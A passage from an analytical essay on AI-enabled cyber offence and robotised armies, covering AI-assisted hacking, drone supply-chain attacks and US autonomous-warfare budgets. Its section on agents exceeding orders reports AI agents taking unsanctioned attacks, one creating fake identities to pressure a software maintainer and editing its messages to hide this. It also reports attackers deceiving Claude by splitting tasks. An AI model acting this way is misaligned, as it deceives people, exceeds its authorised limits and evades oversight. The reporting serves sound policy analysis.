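GTG-1002 suggests that the human jobs that will last longest are choosing targets, approving each escalation and deciding what to steal, all of which people still did. A state force also needs lawyers, people who know what a target does and who depends on it, and someone to make sure that an attack does not destroy a network from which another agency is collecting intelligence. Some military networks have no connection to the internet, so a human agent may have to carry a device inside.

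These jobs could still employ fewer people than the technical work did. As with drones, the number of people who must consent can fall faster than the total number of staff. If two people and their software replace a team of 40, only two can object or leak, even if hundreds of others still defend the force's networks.

### What cyber offence can replace

The case for AI replacing people is strongest in spying. The agents in GTG-1002 stole data and also sorted it, and the sorting would otherwise have occupied analysts who read the language. Stolen plans can also spare an army some dangerous reconnaissance.

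Disrupting a system is easier than keeping it disrupted. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. The attack also cut the remote monitoring of some 5,800 German wind turbines, presumably unintentionally. Ukrainian forces switched to other communications and kept fighting, and the network's operator, Viasat, shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

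In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of machines at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. The company restored its services in eight days. A Ukrainian security official told Reuters that the attackers had been in the company's network since at least May, about seven months before the attack.

AI could shorten the time needed to prepare a cyberattack relative to the outage it causes. If an attacker starts preparing the next attack only when the last outage ends, a service that goes down for eight days after every seven months of preparation is out of action about 4 percent of the time. If preparation took eight days, the service would be out half the time. This calculation unrealistically assumes that defenders never learn from an attack, and they can also use AI to find and repair flaws. Still, repeated attacks could partly make up for the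 short duration of each outage.

Cyber attacks can support a physical strike, though it may be hard to tell how much they add. The security company Mandiant reported in 2023 that Russian hackers had cut power at a Ukrainian substation in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes on the country's infrastructure. An operator can often close a breaker that hackers have opened within hours, while replacing a transformer destroyed by a missile can take months.

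The more recent attacks fit this pattern. Parts of the British benefits department's online services were down for days in late 2026 after what Engadget calls an AI-powered hack. Such an outage can cause hardship and might put pressure on a government, but it does not give anyone control of a town.

Cyber offence can replace some spies and analysts and a few air and artillery strikes, but almost no infantry. Holding ground requires being there to search a building, stop a convoy or arrest someone who refuses to leave, and a program cannot do these things without a body. If an opponent's army consists of networked machines, an attacker could disrupt more of it and perhaps take it over, but would still need those machines to hold the ground.

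### Agents that exceeded their orders

A commander also needs to know that an automated attacker will stay within its orders. In July 2026 AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks when its security staff noticed data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

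In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and edited its earlier messages to look harmless when somebody challenged it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

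The numbers imply that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such an action, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A commander could not apply these error rates elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous requests and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.

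The agents' instructions were unclear as well. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. A human tester would probably have asked for help, or at least have known that deceiving a stranger was not part of the job. But faulty instructions do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

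War would create many of the same conditions, including hard tasks, incomplete orders and pressure to succeed. An army might also remove the filters on purpose, as AISI did, because they would block the work it wanted done. An agent could then spread an attack to a neutral country's hospitals before anyone noticed, which could cause a diplomatic crisis. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the unauthorised behaviour had begun three days earlier.

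Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in browsing and office work. Both findings can be true, because an agent that behaves well in office work may not do so when its job is to attack. The simulated attacks are the more relevant test for military use.

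An AI agent that exceeds its orders does not check a ruler's power the way a disobedient soldier can. Claude's training led it to resist taking part in attacks, but the GTG-1002 operators deceived it by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless separately. A ruler could therefore end up with software that can easily be deceived into carrying out an unlawful attack and is also difficult to keep within the limits of a lawful one.

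### The companies that own the capability

The strongest known cyber capability belongs to private companies. During OpenAI's testing, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two software flaws that the developers did not know about. An intelligence agency might have kept the flaws secret for later use, but OpenAI began reporting them to the developers. OpenAI also decides which outsiders get its less restricted models, and in August 2026 it offered a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted defenders (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

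Suppliers can also watch their customers and cut them off. The GTG-1002 group built its operation around a commercial service from Anthropic, which banned the group's accounts as it identified them over ten days. No government could comfortably rely on an attack force that a foreign company can switch off. Even a domestic supplier may refuse some uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Exclusive access might also give a company, or an official who controls it, unusual power at home.

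That exclusivity may not last long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, beyond the developer's control. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. ARTEX already runs mostly on Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, according to an FBI alert that The Vanguard USA describes. A state willing to wait a few months can therefore do without a supplier's permission, though the defenders it attacks may have had the stronger models first.

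## Cyber attacks on robotised forces

Drones that share a software stack (the set of programs a machine runs on) also share its flaws, so an attacker who learns to exploit a flaw in one drone can often use it on the others, perhaps within the same minute. To turn soldiers against their government, by contrast, an enemy has to persuade them one by one or win over their officers, and anyone he approaches may report him. If each soldier has a 1 percent chance of reporting him, his chance of approaching 500 of them without being reported is below 1 percent.

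Armies have always been able to fail all at once. A rumour can make a regiment run, and air forces have long grounded whole fleets after finding a fault in one aircraft. But with software, an enemy can cause the failure from another country and choose when it happens. Some software flaws also let an attacker take control of a fleet, which a mechanical fault does not.

### Four effects

Suppose 100 armed robots guard a bridge while operators supervise them remotely. An attacker who blinds this force cuts off the pictures and messages the operators use to monitor it. If he disables it, the robots stop working. If he misdirects it, the robots keep working but act on false information, and may drive to the wrong bridge or fire on the wrong trucks. If he takes control of it, the robots follow his orders.

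Taking control of robots is usually the hardest form of attack. The attacker has to understand the command software, keep a link open, shut out the owners and keep the machines running. The Ukrainian machine-gun robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days needed servicing every 48 hours, so a hijacker could have used it for only about two days unless its crew kept servicing it for him. But an attacker with his own troops may not need control, because his soldiers can cross a bridge if the robots guarding it stand still for an hour.

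No publicly known cyberattack has given anyone lasting control of a large armed force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes such attacks as a serious danger, acknowledges that current military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup.

Most claims that cyber attacks have blinded an enemy come from the attackers. In March 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that space and cyber operations had left Iran unable "to see, coordinate or respond effectively" (Nextgov, *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran*, 2026). US officials also told The Record that, during the 2025 strikes, hackers had hit a military system connected to Iran's nuclear sites, which helped to stop Iran from firing missiles at American aircraft (*US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025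 strikes*, 2026). If so, the hackers may have needed to break into only something the launchers relied on, rather than the launchers themselves. Bombs and jamming can also disable air defences, so it is hard to tell how much the hacking contributed.

In May 2026 Lithuania said that Russia had steered Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*. This is spoofing, in which an attacker misdirects a machine by sending it false signals, for example about its position. Spoofing does not require breaking into the drone's software, but it gives the attacker much less than full control, since pushing a drone off course does not let him choose what it attacks.

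### What the machines depend on

A robotised force depends on radio links, satellite services, software updates, the companies that supply them, and the software officers use to direct the machines. Its commanders rarely control all of these.

A supplier can disable part of a force without hacking it. Ukraine required users of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to register their terminals, and the disconnection of unregistered terminals weakened Russian communications, according to razomua.media's *Starlink shutdown weakened enemy communications*. The outlet expected Russia to adapt, but thought the delay gave Ukrainian troops a chance of local successes.

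Suppliers can also be easier to break into than the forces they serve. 24 Kanal describes a hacking campaign against Ukraine's drone supply chain that began in February 2026. The attackers posed as a drone company to get into the computers of defence and procurement organisations. Stolen designs or settings for interceptor drones could help an enemy develop ways to defeat them, even if every interceptor still worked normally.

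### The Viasat attack

The best-documented case of disabling many devices at once is the 2022 attack on the modems of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruders reached the part of the network that staff used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at the same time, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Most of the active modems in Ukraine on that part of the network went offline, along with many elsewhere in Europe. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the attack also disrupted emergency services in France.

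The attackers used the owner's means of control to attack the modems. Any fleet managed from one place is exposed to the same kind of attack, though its owner may have protected that place much better than the modems' owner did.

Repairs took far longer than the attack. Viasat says a factory reset could fully restore the modems. Some were repaired over the air, but the company shipped replacements where that was too slow. If a technician needed half an hour to restore each robot, 1,000 robots would take 500 hours of work, some of it perhaps within range of enemy drones.

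Accounts of the military damage conflict. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) reports that Reuters reviewed contracts showing KA-SAT had served Ukrainian military and police units. Both accounts can be true if those units bought their service through ordinary distributors. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a "really huge loss in communications", which many journalists took to mean the army's communications.

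Zhora later said that the army relied mainly on land lines, used satellite only as a backup, and could still coordinate its forces, as Zetter reports in *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications, Official Says*. Critics replied that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zetter that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much. EuRepoC (2023), a research consortium that tracks cyber incidents, also judges that the effect on military and police communications was limited.

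That reading seems better, though Zhora had an obvious reason to play down the damage. The attack shows that hackers can disable thousands of devices at once, but it doesn't show that this would stop an army with other ways to communicate. A force of remotely steered robots might have fared worse, because operators cannot use a telephone line between headquarters to steer a robot that has lost its satellite link.

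### Tests of American weapons

The strongest public evidence that attackers can take control of weapons comes from the Pentagon's own test teams. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that between 2012 and 2017 these teams found flaws that could endanger a mission in nearly all the major weapon systems that underwent operational testing during development. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw and manipulate the system.

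Operators often failed to notice the testers' attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. On another system, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but operators ignored it because it was always red. When testers rebooted a third system, its operators did not suspect an attack because it often crashed. Known flaws also went unfixed. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and officials attributed the failure to fix the rest to contractor error.

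Some programme officials objected that testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations answered that real attackers have more time and money. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while a state could spend years. The testers' argument is stronger, particularly because they mostly used basic to moderate techniques.

Even so, the tests do not show that an enemy could seize an American fleet. Each finding applied to one system on one date, and engineers may have fixed the flaws before the weapon entered service. One system kept out remote intruders but not insiders or people with physical access, which matters for coups because the plotters are often insiders. Because weapons take so long to develop, the results also generally reflect policies that predate the stricter rules the Pentagon began introducing in 2014. The tests are therefore weak evidence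 about the security of American weapons in 2026. They are still good evidence that officials can be confident in a system that two people can take over in a day.

### The false drone update

In late October 2026 the German manufacturer Quantum Systems discovered intruders in its network. According to TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*, they had planted malicious code on an internal server and disguised it as an update to QBase, the program used to plan flights for the company's Vector reconnaissance drone. Ukraine and the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, both fly the Vector. The false update reached servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers, but not the aircraft.

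Rzeczpospolita's *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona* reports that inspectors noticed an unscheduled update. That article and UA.News' *Quantum Systems reports cyberattack in Germany*, both drawing on *Der Spiegel*, report that the Bundeswehr then temporarily grounded all its Quantum Systems drones. According to UA.News, the German defence ministry did not comment on the reported grounding, and Quantum Systems said there was no risk to users. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

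If the grounding took place, the attackers disabled the fleet for a time without touching a drone. Grounding the fleet was sensible, since the Bundeswehr could not yet know how far the code had spread. But just before an attack, an enemy could exploit that caution by planting code it expects inspectors to find.

The case shows that one supplier's update system can carry malicious code to several customers at once, but not that the code could have steered a Vector or changed what its cameras sent back. Hackers have used the same route to cause far more damage outside the military. In 2017 a false update to Ukrainian accounting software infected computers in at least 65 countries, according to Rzeczpospolita.

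### How much several suppliers help

A government can reduce the danger from cyber attacks by buying its robots from several suppliers whose machines run on different software. How much this helps depends on which loss the government wants to prevent.

Suppose each supplier's stack has a 10 percent chance of being compromised during a war, stacks fail independently, and suppliers have equal shares of the force. With three suppliers, the government loses most of its force only if at least two stacks fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. The last column of the table adds a 5 percent chance of a flaw common to all the stacks. The 10 and 5 percent figures are illustrative.

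| Suppliers | Lose most of the force | Lose at least one supplier's share | Lose most of the force, with a possible common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 27% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 41% | 5.8% |

More suppliers make a catastrophic loss less likely and a partial loss more likely. Without the common flaw, the average loss is 10 percent of the force in every row. A state that fears a foreign invasion may welcome this trade-off, because it can keep fighting with two thirds of its machines.

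Splitting the force among several suppliers may be a bad defence against a coup. Forethought points out that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. If a third of the force were enough to seize the capital, and each supplier's stack had an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, going from one supplier to three equal ones would raise the risk from 10 to 27 percent, because any one of the three stacks would be enough. With five equal suppliers, the attacker would need two stacks, and the risk would fall to about 8 percent.

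Diversity also raises the chance of losing most of the force if each stack is more likely to fail than to hold, so several weak suppliers are no substitute for a strong one. If the attacker has a 60 percent chance of defeating each stack, the chance of losing most of the force rises from 60 percent with one supplier to 65 percent with three and 68 percent with five.

With three suppliers, the chance of losing most of the force is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or 7.7 percent. Adding suppliers shrinks only the second term, so the risk cannot fall below the 5 percent chance of a flaw shared by all suppliers. Going from three suppliers to five lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points, while keeping three and halving the chance of a shared flaw lowers it by 2.4.

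Machines from different suppliers could plausibly share flaws, because suppliers often build on the same software and techniques. GAO notes that many weapon systems use commercial and open-source software and inherit its weaknesses. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a widespread weakness in neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition. Attackers could craft data that made the networks misidentify things with high confidence, and nobody then had a complete remedy. Forethought expects AI to make shared flaws a bigger problem if one company's systems design most military machines in a hurry and reuse the same software. Even today, machines from three suppliers could share a weakness if they all take orders through one command program.

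Keeping three stacks fully independent is expensive because each needs its own spare parts and training courses, and mechanics who know one may not be able to repair another. A government that buys from several suppliers for security therefore gives up some of the staff savings that made robots attractive.

### How defenders can limit the damage

Separate networks limit how far an attacker can get. The Viasat attack affected one consumer part of KA-SAT, while other users of the same satellite kept their service. During the outage at the mobile operator Kyivstar, a Ukrainian army spokesman said that front-line troops were unaffected because they used other communications, according to UNN's *The military use a different connection*. He had a reason to reassure the public, but his explanation is plausible. However, complete separation would also prevent a machine from receiving new orders or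 software fixes.

Manual fallback means that people can do the work, or at least stop the machines, when the software fails. Ukraine's land lines served this purpose in 2022. A robotised force finds it harder to keep a fallback, because the drivers and radio operators who would take over are among the people automation was meant to replace. The remaining staff also have to practise, because an officer who has planned attacks only with software for five years will probably plan badly without it on the first day of a war.

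AI systems that find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. Forethought recommends using the strongest models to secure critical systems before armies deploy autonomous forces widely. Defenders have some advantages, since they can read their own code and test their own machines openly. But they also have to fix the flaws they find, and one programme fixed only 1 in 20. Engineers have to write each repair, check that it does not break anything and install it on every machine. They also have to protect the update system that delivers it.

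Attackers also face difficulties, mainly that their access may not last. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* explains that they have to map networks and set up hidden access long before an operation, sometimes by years. In the meantime, the defender may remove that access by replacing a server or fixing a flaw for unrelated reasons. If access to a stack has a 10 percent chance of disappearing each month, it has a 53 percent chance of lasting six months. An attacker who needs access to two such stacks has a 28 percent chance of still having both after six months, assuming the losses are independent. Attackers also cannot rehearse on the real force without risking discovery.

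Attackers can also lose their access to a system by using it. According to Watson's *Russland-Drohnen*, Ukrainian hackers broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian servicemen and watched the systems that drone operators used. They passed what they saw to Ukrainian forces in real time but never controlled the drones. By February 2026, after more than six months, the access had lost its value, partly because Ukraine had successfully attacked Russian command posts and launch sites. This account comes from the hackers' side. If it is right, they gained a good deal by only watching, and might have lost the access much sooner if they had tried to disable anything.

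These difficulties may help explain why Russian cyber operations in Ukraine fell short of the "cyber Pearl Harbour" that many expected, though RUSI's *All Quiet on the Cyber Front* notes that explanations differ. The same difficulties protect a force less well against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A group trying to seize a capital might need access for a single night, whereas an invader who has to keep an army disabled for months must regain access each time the defender repairs a flaw.

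## What states are buying and how they are reorganising

Governments usually announce robot forces years before they have them. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for uncrewed systems, about 237 times what the office responsible for them had received the year before. By early December Congress had enacted none of it. China and Russia are adding drones to their very large armies, and South Korea wants robots mainly because it has too few young men.

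### From Replicator to the $54 billion request

The American programme began with Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) describes its goal as fielding thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. Most were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them.

In late 2025 the Pentagon created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) to speed up mass production of uncrewed systems, and the group absorbed Replicator. The military news site Task & Purpose reports that DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion.

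Some accounts, including Trimble's Aviation Week article *Debrief*, give $54.6 billion rather than $53.6 billion. The extra billion is probably in the ordinary annual budget, because the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name since 2025, puts the whole $53.6 billion in a separate request for one-off funding. The law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2026) gives a larger figure of about $74 billion by adding up all the drone and counter-drone lines in the department's budget.

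The $53.6 billion has five parts:

| Purpose | Billion dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems and supporting their manufacturers | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying robots under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| People, training and exercises | 4.3 | 8% |

Less than a third of the requested money would buy machines. The supply money would pay for leased sites and thousands of container platforms, and the last budget line would pay to train operators, planners and commanders. The Pentagon evidently expects its robots to need extensive support. It also wants software for "intent-based tasking", a step towards units that fight under a mission order, though the budget request doesn't show how well such software works.

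A separate $500 million would pay to automate some of the Pentagon's work, including maintenance and intelligence reporting. Another $46 billion would go to AI infrastructure, much of it government-owned. Owning the computers would make the Pentagon less dependent on commercial data centres, but it could still depend on companies for the models to run on them.

The jump from $226 million exaggerates the growth. According to Task & Purpose, the group could spread the new money over up to five years. That would average $10.7 billion a year, about 47 times the 2026 figure. The Pentagon was also buying drones through other programmes already. Fox News' *War Secretary Hegseth highlights US 'Drone Dominance' push for mass adoption* reports that one of them, Drone Dominance, had $1 billion from a 2025 spending law.

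### What Congress has passed

The $53.6 billion depends on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told an Army conference that the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems. This was most likely a round figure for the same money, since the department's own overview shows that the $53.6 billion was also a reconciliation request. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) calls the two sums separate, but adding them would most likely count the same money twice.

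The reconciliation bill is unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Democrats, who are due to take control of both chambers in January 2027, have promised closer oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

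The ordinary spending bills would provide much less. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for DAWG. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed an additional $3 billion, about 6 percent of the reconciliation request. The same draft includes $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, more than 65 times the additional $3 billion.

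Neither bill had become law by early December. Congress had passed no regular 2027 spending bill when the fiscal year began, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) notes that a temporary measure ran until 11 December. Negotiators were discussing another that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Temporary measures generally hold spending near the previous year's level, which was about $226 million for DAWG.

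### From money to working machines

After a budget is enacted, officials still have to sign contracts, factories have to build the machines, and units have to learn to use and repair them. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of its share of the money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee, which prefers annual funding and has an interest in controlling it, argues that manufacturers will not expand for money that may come only once.

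Replicator fell behind even after it was funded. The Pentagon requested $500 million for it in fiscal 2025, but press reports put deliveries by the August deadline in the hundreds rather than the thousands. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* blames unreliable hardware and supply chain bottlenecks. The article is an opinion piece that seems to confuse Replicator's targets with those of a later programme, but its explanation is plausible, because a factory that makes ten good drones a week may need new suppliers, new tools and a different battery before it can make a thousand.

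The newer targets are much higher. In December 2025 the Army said $1 billion would buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or about $2,900 each. Hegseth promised tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. In October 2026 he spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems "this year", which fits the earlier schedule only if he meant fiscal year 2027, which had just begun. At Ukraine's projected rate of five million drones a year, making 340,000 would take about 25 days.

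### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is reorganising faster than Congress is funding the changes. In April 2026 Hegseth said he would soon announce a subordinate headquarters for autonomous warfare. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a full combatant command under a four-star officer (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth announced such a command on 30 September, with a target date of 1 October 2027 for establishing it.

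An American combatant command normally directs operations in one region, such as the Middle East, or in one field, such as cyber. The Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip the forces it uses. Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities" too. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains that this would mean control over people, money and purchasing. US Special Operations Command already has some such powers.

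It is still unclear how far the plan would concentrate power. One commander could influence which robots the military buys, who operates them and how they fight. But each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, wants drones and ground robots to go to ordinary units rather than specialist formations. If that happens, the new command might set standards for machines that hundreds of other commanders control.

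An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the team was to consult Congress about the new powers by 31 December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. Vincent also reports that the command requires legislation. The annual defence policy bill could provide it, but lawmakers were still negotiating that bill in late November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*).

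The memo's fallback, if Congress does not act, is that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation cannot give the commander powers the secretary lacks or money Congress has not approved, but it could let the headquarters hire staff, write doctrine and take over existing programmes before lawmakers have attached any conditions.

The services are also creating careers for the people who will run the machines. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Hegseth, when he announced the command, said each military department would phase in new occupational specialties for autonomy. The Army has a robotics specialty, 390A, for warrant officers, who are technical experts ranking between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Telle said the specialty would let them keep their skills long enough to teach other soldiers.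 Primary Ignition's *Pentagon Drone Production Funding Push Reaches $50B in New Reconciliation* (2026) reports that the Army has also renamed its Futures and Concepts Command the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

This supports Layton's prediction that robot armies would need skilled technicians long before they could do without many soldiers. A permanent career could also give operators their own professional standards and colleagues, which might matter if they receive an order they think is unlawful.

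Suppliers are also involved in the planning. Hegseth chose Elon Musk, Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Its report is due on 28 January 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Musk and Luckey know the technology well, but their companies could profit from meeting the needs they identify.

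### China's "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into mechanisation, "informationisation" and "intelligentisation". An informationised force connects its weapons and headquarters through computer networks. In an intelligentised force, AI also takes over part of the work of finding targets, planning and steering machines. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was "on the horizon" and that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had not yet finished mechanising.

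China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) already flies armed and reconnaissance drones. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it also showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. The parade is evidence that these machines exist, but not that the PLA has many of them or that they work when an enemy jams their communications.

Automation could strengthen or weaken the Communist Party's control of the PLA. The PLA is the Party's army, and political commissars share authority with its commanders. If leaders in Beijing could direct machines themselves, they would depend less on the loyalty of officers in the provinces. But commissars cannot question a targeting program the way they can question a hesitant colonel, and a Party committee may be too slow to supervise decisions that software makes in seconds. The Party would also have to watch the engineers who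 maintain the software.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese military writers were concerned about data, networks and whether commanders could trust AI systems. These concerns are mainly about failure in battle and do not show how the writers think AI would affect Party control. A lack of open objections would be weak evidence that they see no threat to that control, since an officer could hardly publish an article arguing that a Party programme endangered the Party.

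The PLA also has an ordinary reason to want decision software. Its own press has complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions. Software might help these officers, but they would struggle to notice its mistakes.

### Russia adds robots and soldiers

In 2024 Russia set up Rubicon, a centre that develops drone tactics and sends out units to hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles. The attacks on pilots show that a remotely operated force still has people whom an enemy can kill to stop its machines. In November 2025 a Russian officer announced that the Unmanned Systems Forces now existed as a separate branch.

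Russia has not treated these forces as a substitute for soldiers. In September 2024 President Putin raised the authorised number of active troops from 1.32 million to 1.5 million. That summer he had roughly doubled the federal bonus for signing a military contract, to 400,000 roubles. A government that expected drones to replace its infantry soon would have less reason to pay so much for recruits. A war of attrition may hide some substitution, as it does in Ukraine, but Russia still planned for more troops overall.

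### South Korea's missing conscripts

South Korea has the clearest shortage of potential soldiers. Its armed forces shrank by 20 percent in six years, to about 450,000, according to defence ministry figures that Reuters reported in August 2025. The number of 20-year-old men fell by 30 percent over the same period, to 230,000. Even if every man served, age groups of that size would supply only around 345,000 conscripts at a time, because service lasts about 18 months.

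Low birth rates were one cause. Another was the government's decision to cut army service from 21 months to 18, which by itself would reduce the number of conscripts in uniform by about 14 percent. A future government could reverse that decision, though young voters would probably object.

The ministry hopes that machines will fill part of the gap. Its 2023 reform plan, Defence Innovation 4.0, proposed combining crewed and uncrewed units, with the machines moving from remote control to partial and then full autonomy. Remote control may not help much, since each machine still needs an operator. However, the ministry could recruit operators from among older people or civilians who could not serve as infantry.

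### Have robots reduced planned troop numbers?

Several governments have planned smaller armies while investing in technology, but these cuts do not show that robots have made soldiers unnecessary. Under its 2018 reform, South Korea planned to cut its troops from 618,000 to 500,000 by 2022 and compensate with better equipment. The shrinking population was forcing numbers down anyway, so the equipment was more a response to the cut than its cause.

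Britain came closer to cutting soldiers because of technology. In 2021 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced a reduction in the army's trained strength from 76,500 to 72,500, arguing that "greater effect can be delivered by fewer people". He was referring to technology and faster deployment, not only robots. The army was also already short of its previous target of 82,000. In 2025 the next government's defence review recommended a small increase in regular troops when money allowed. An official can therefore use technology to justify a cut before anyone has shown that it can do the work of the soldiers being cut.

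The US Army announced in 2024 that it would remove about 24,000 posts overall, many of them already empty. It cut posts designed for counter-insurgency and added some in air defence and counter-drone units. In that case the spread of drones increased the demand for soldiers who defend against them.

### Why governments say they want robots

Cost is the best-documented American motive. Hegseth has complained about using $2 million missiles to shoot down cheap drones, and the November memo made "winning the cost exchange" part of the new command's mission. The emphasis on small one-way attack drones fits this motive, because they replace missiles and shells more directly than they replace infantry.

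Fear of falling behind rivals also plays a large part in these decisions. Hegseth named Project Agincourt after the battle of 1415, in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, and he presented the new command as a response to the war in Ukraine. The Senate committee cites China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in its case for more spending. Even legislators who dislike the administration's funding method accept the argument from rivalry, although it can be used to justify almost any weapon.

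There is less direct evidence that the wish to avoid casualties drives American purchases. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that a drone could save a soldier's life by defending a front-line position in their place. But Jensen is an outside analyst, and the request does not specify how much of its $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems would buy ground robots that could do this. The evidence for this motive is much stronger in Ukraine, where drivers can be killed on the way to the front, and the evidence for manpower as a motive is strongest in South Korea.

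Political reliability is the hardest motive to document, since rulers are unlikely to say they want robots because they distrust their soldiers. Some rulers clearly have grounds for distrust. The Wagner mercenary group marched towards Moscow in June 2023, and in October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party expelled two of its most senior military leaders, He Weidong and Miao Hua. But Russia then enlarged its army, and Beijing accused the two men of corruption and breaches of discipline. Neither case shows that distrust led to automation. Even a government that buys robots to save money, though, would end up with fewer people who could refuse orders to use force.

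## Soldiers' power to refuse orders

An order to clear a parliament or fire on a crowd has to pass from a minister to a general, then to a brigade commander, and so on down to a private with a rifle. Any of them can refuse, pretend to have misunderstood, falsely report that the road is blocked, or aim high. Rulers who want to break the law depend on these people to obey, and so do officers who want to overthrow a ruler.

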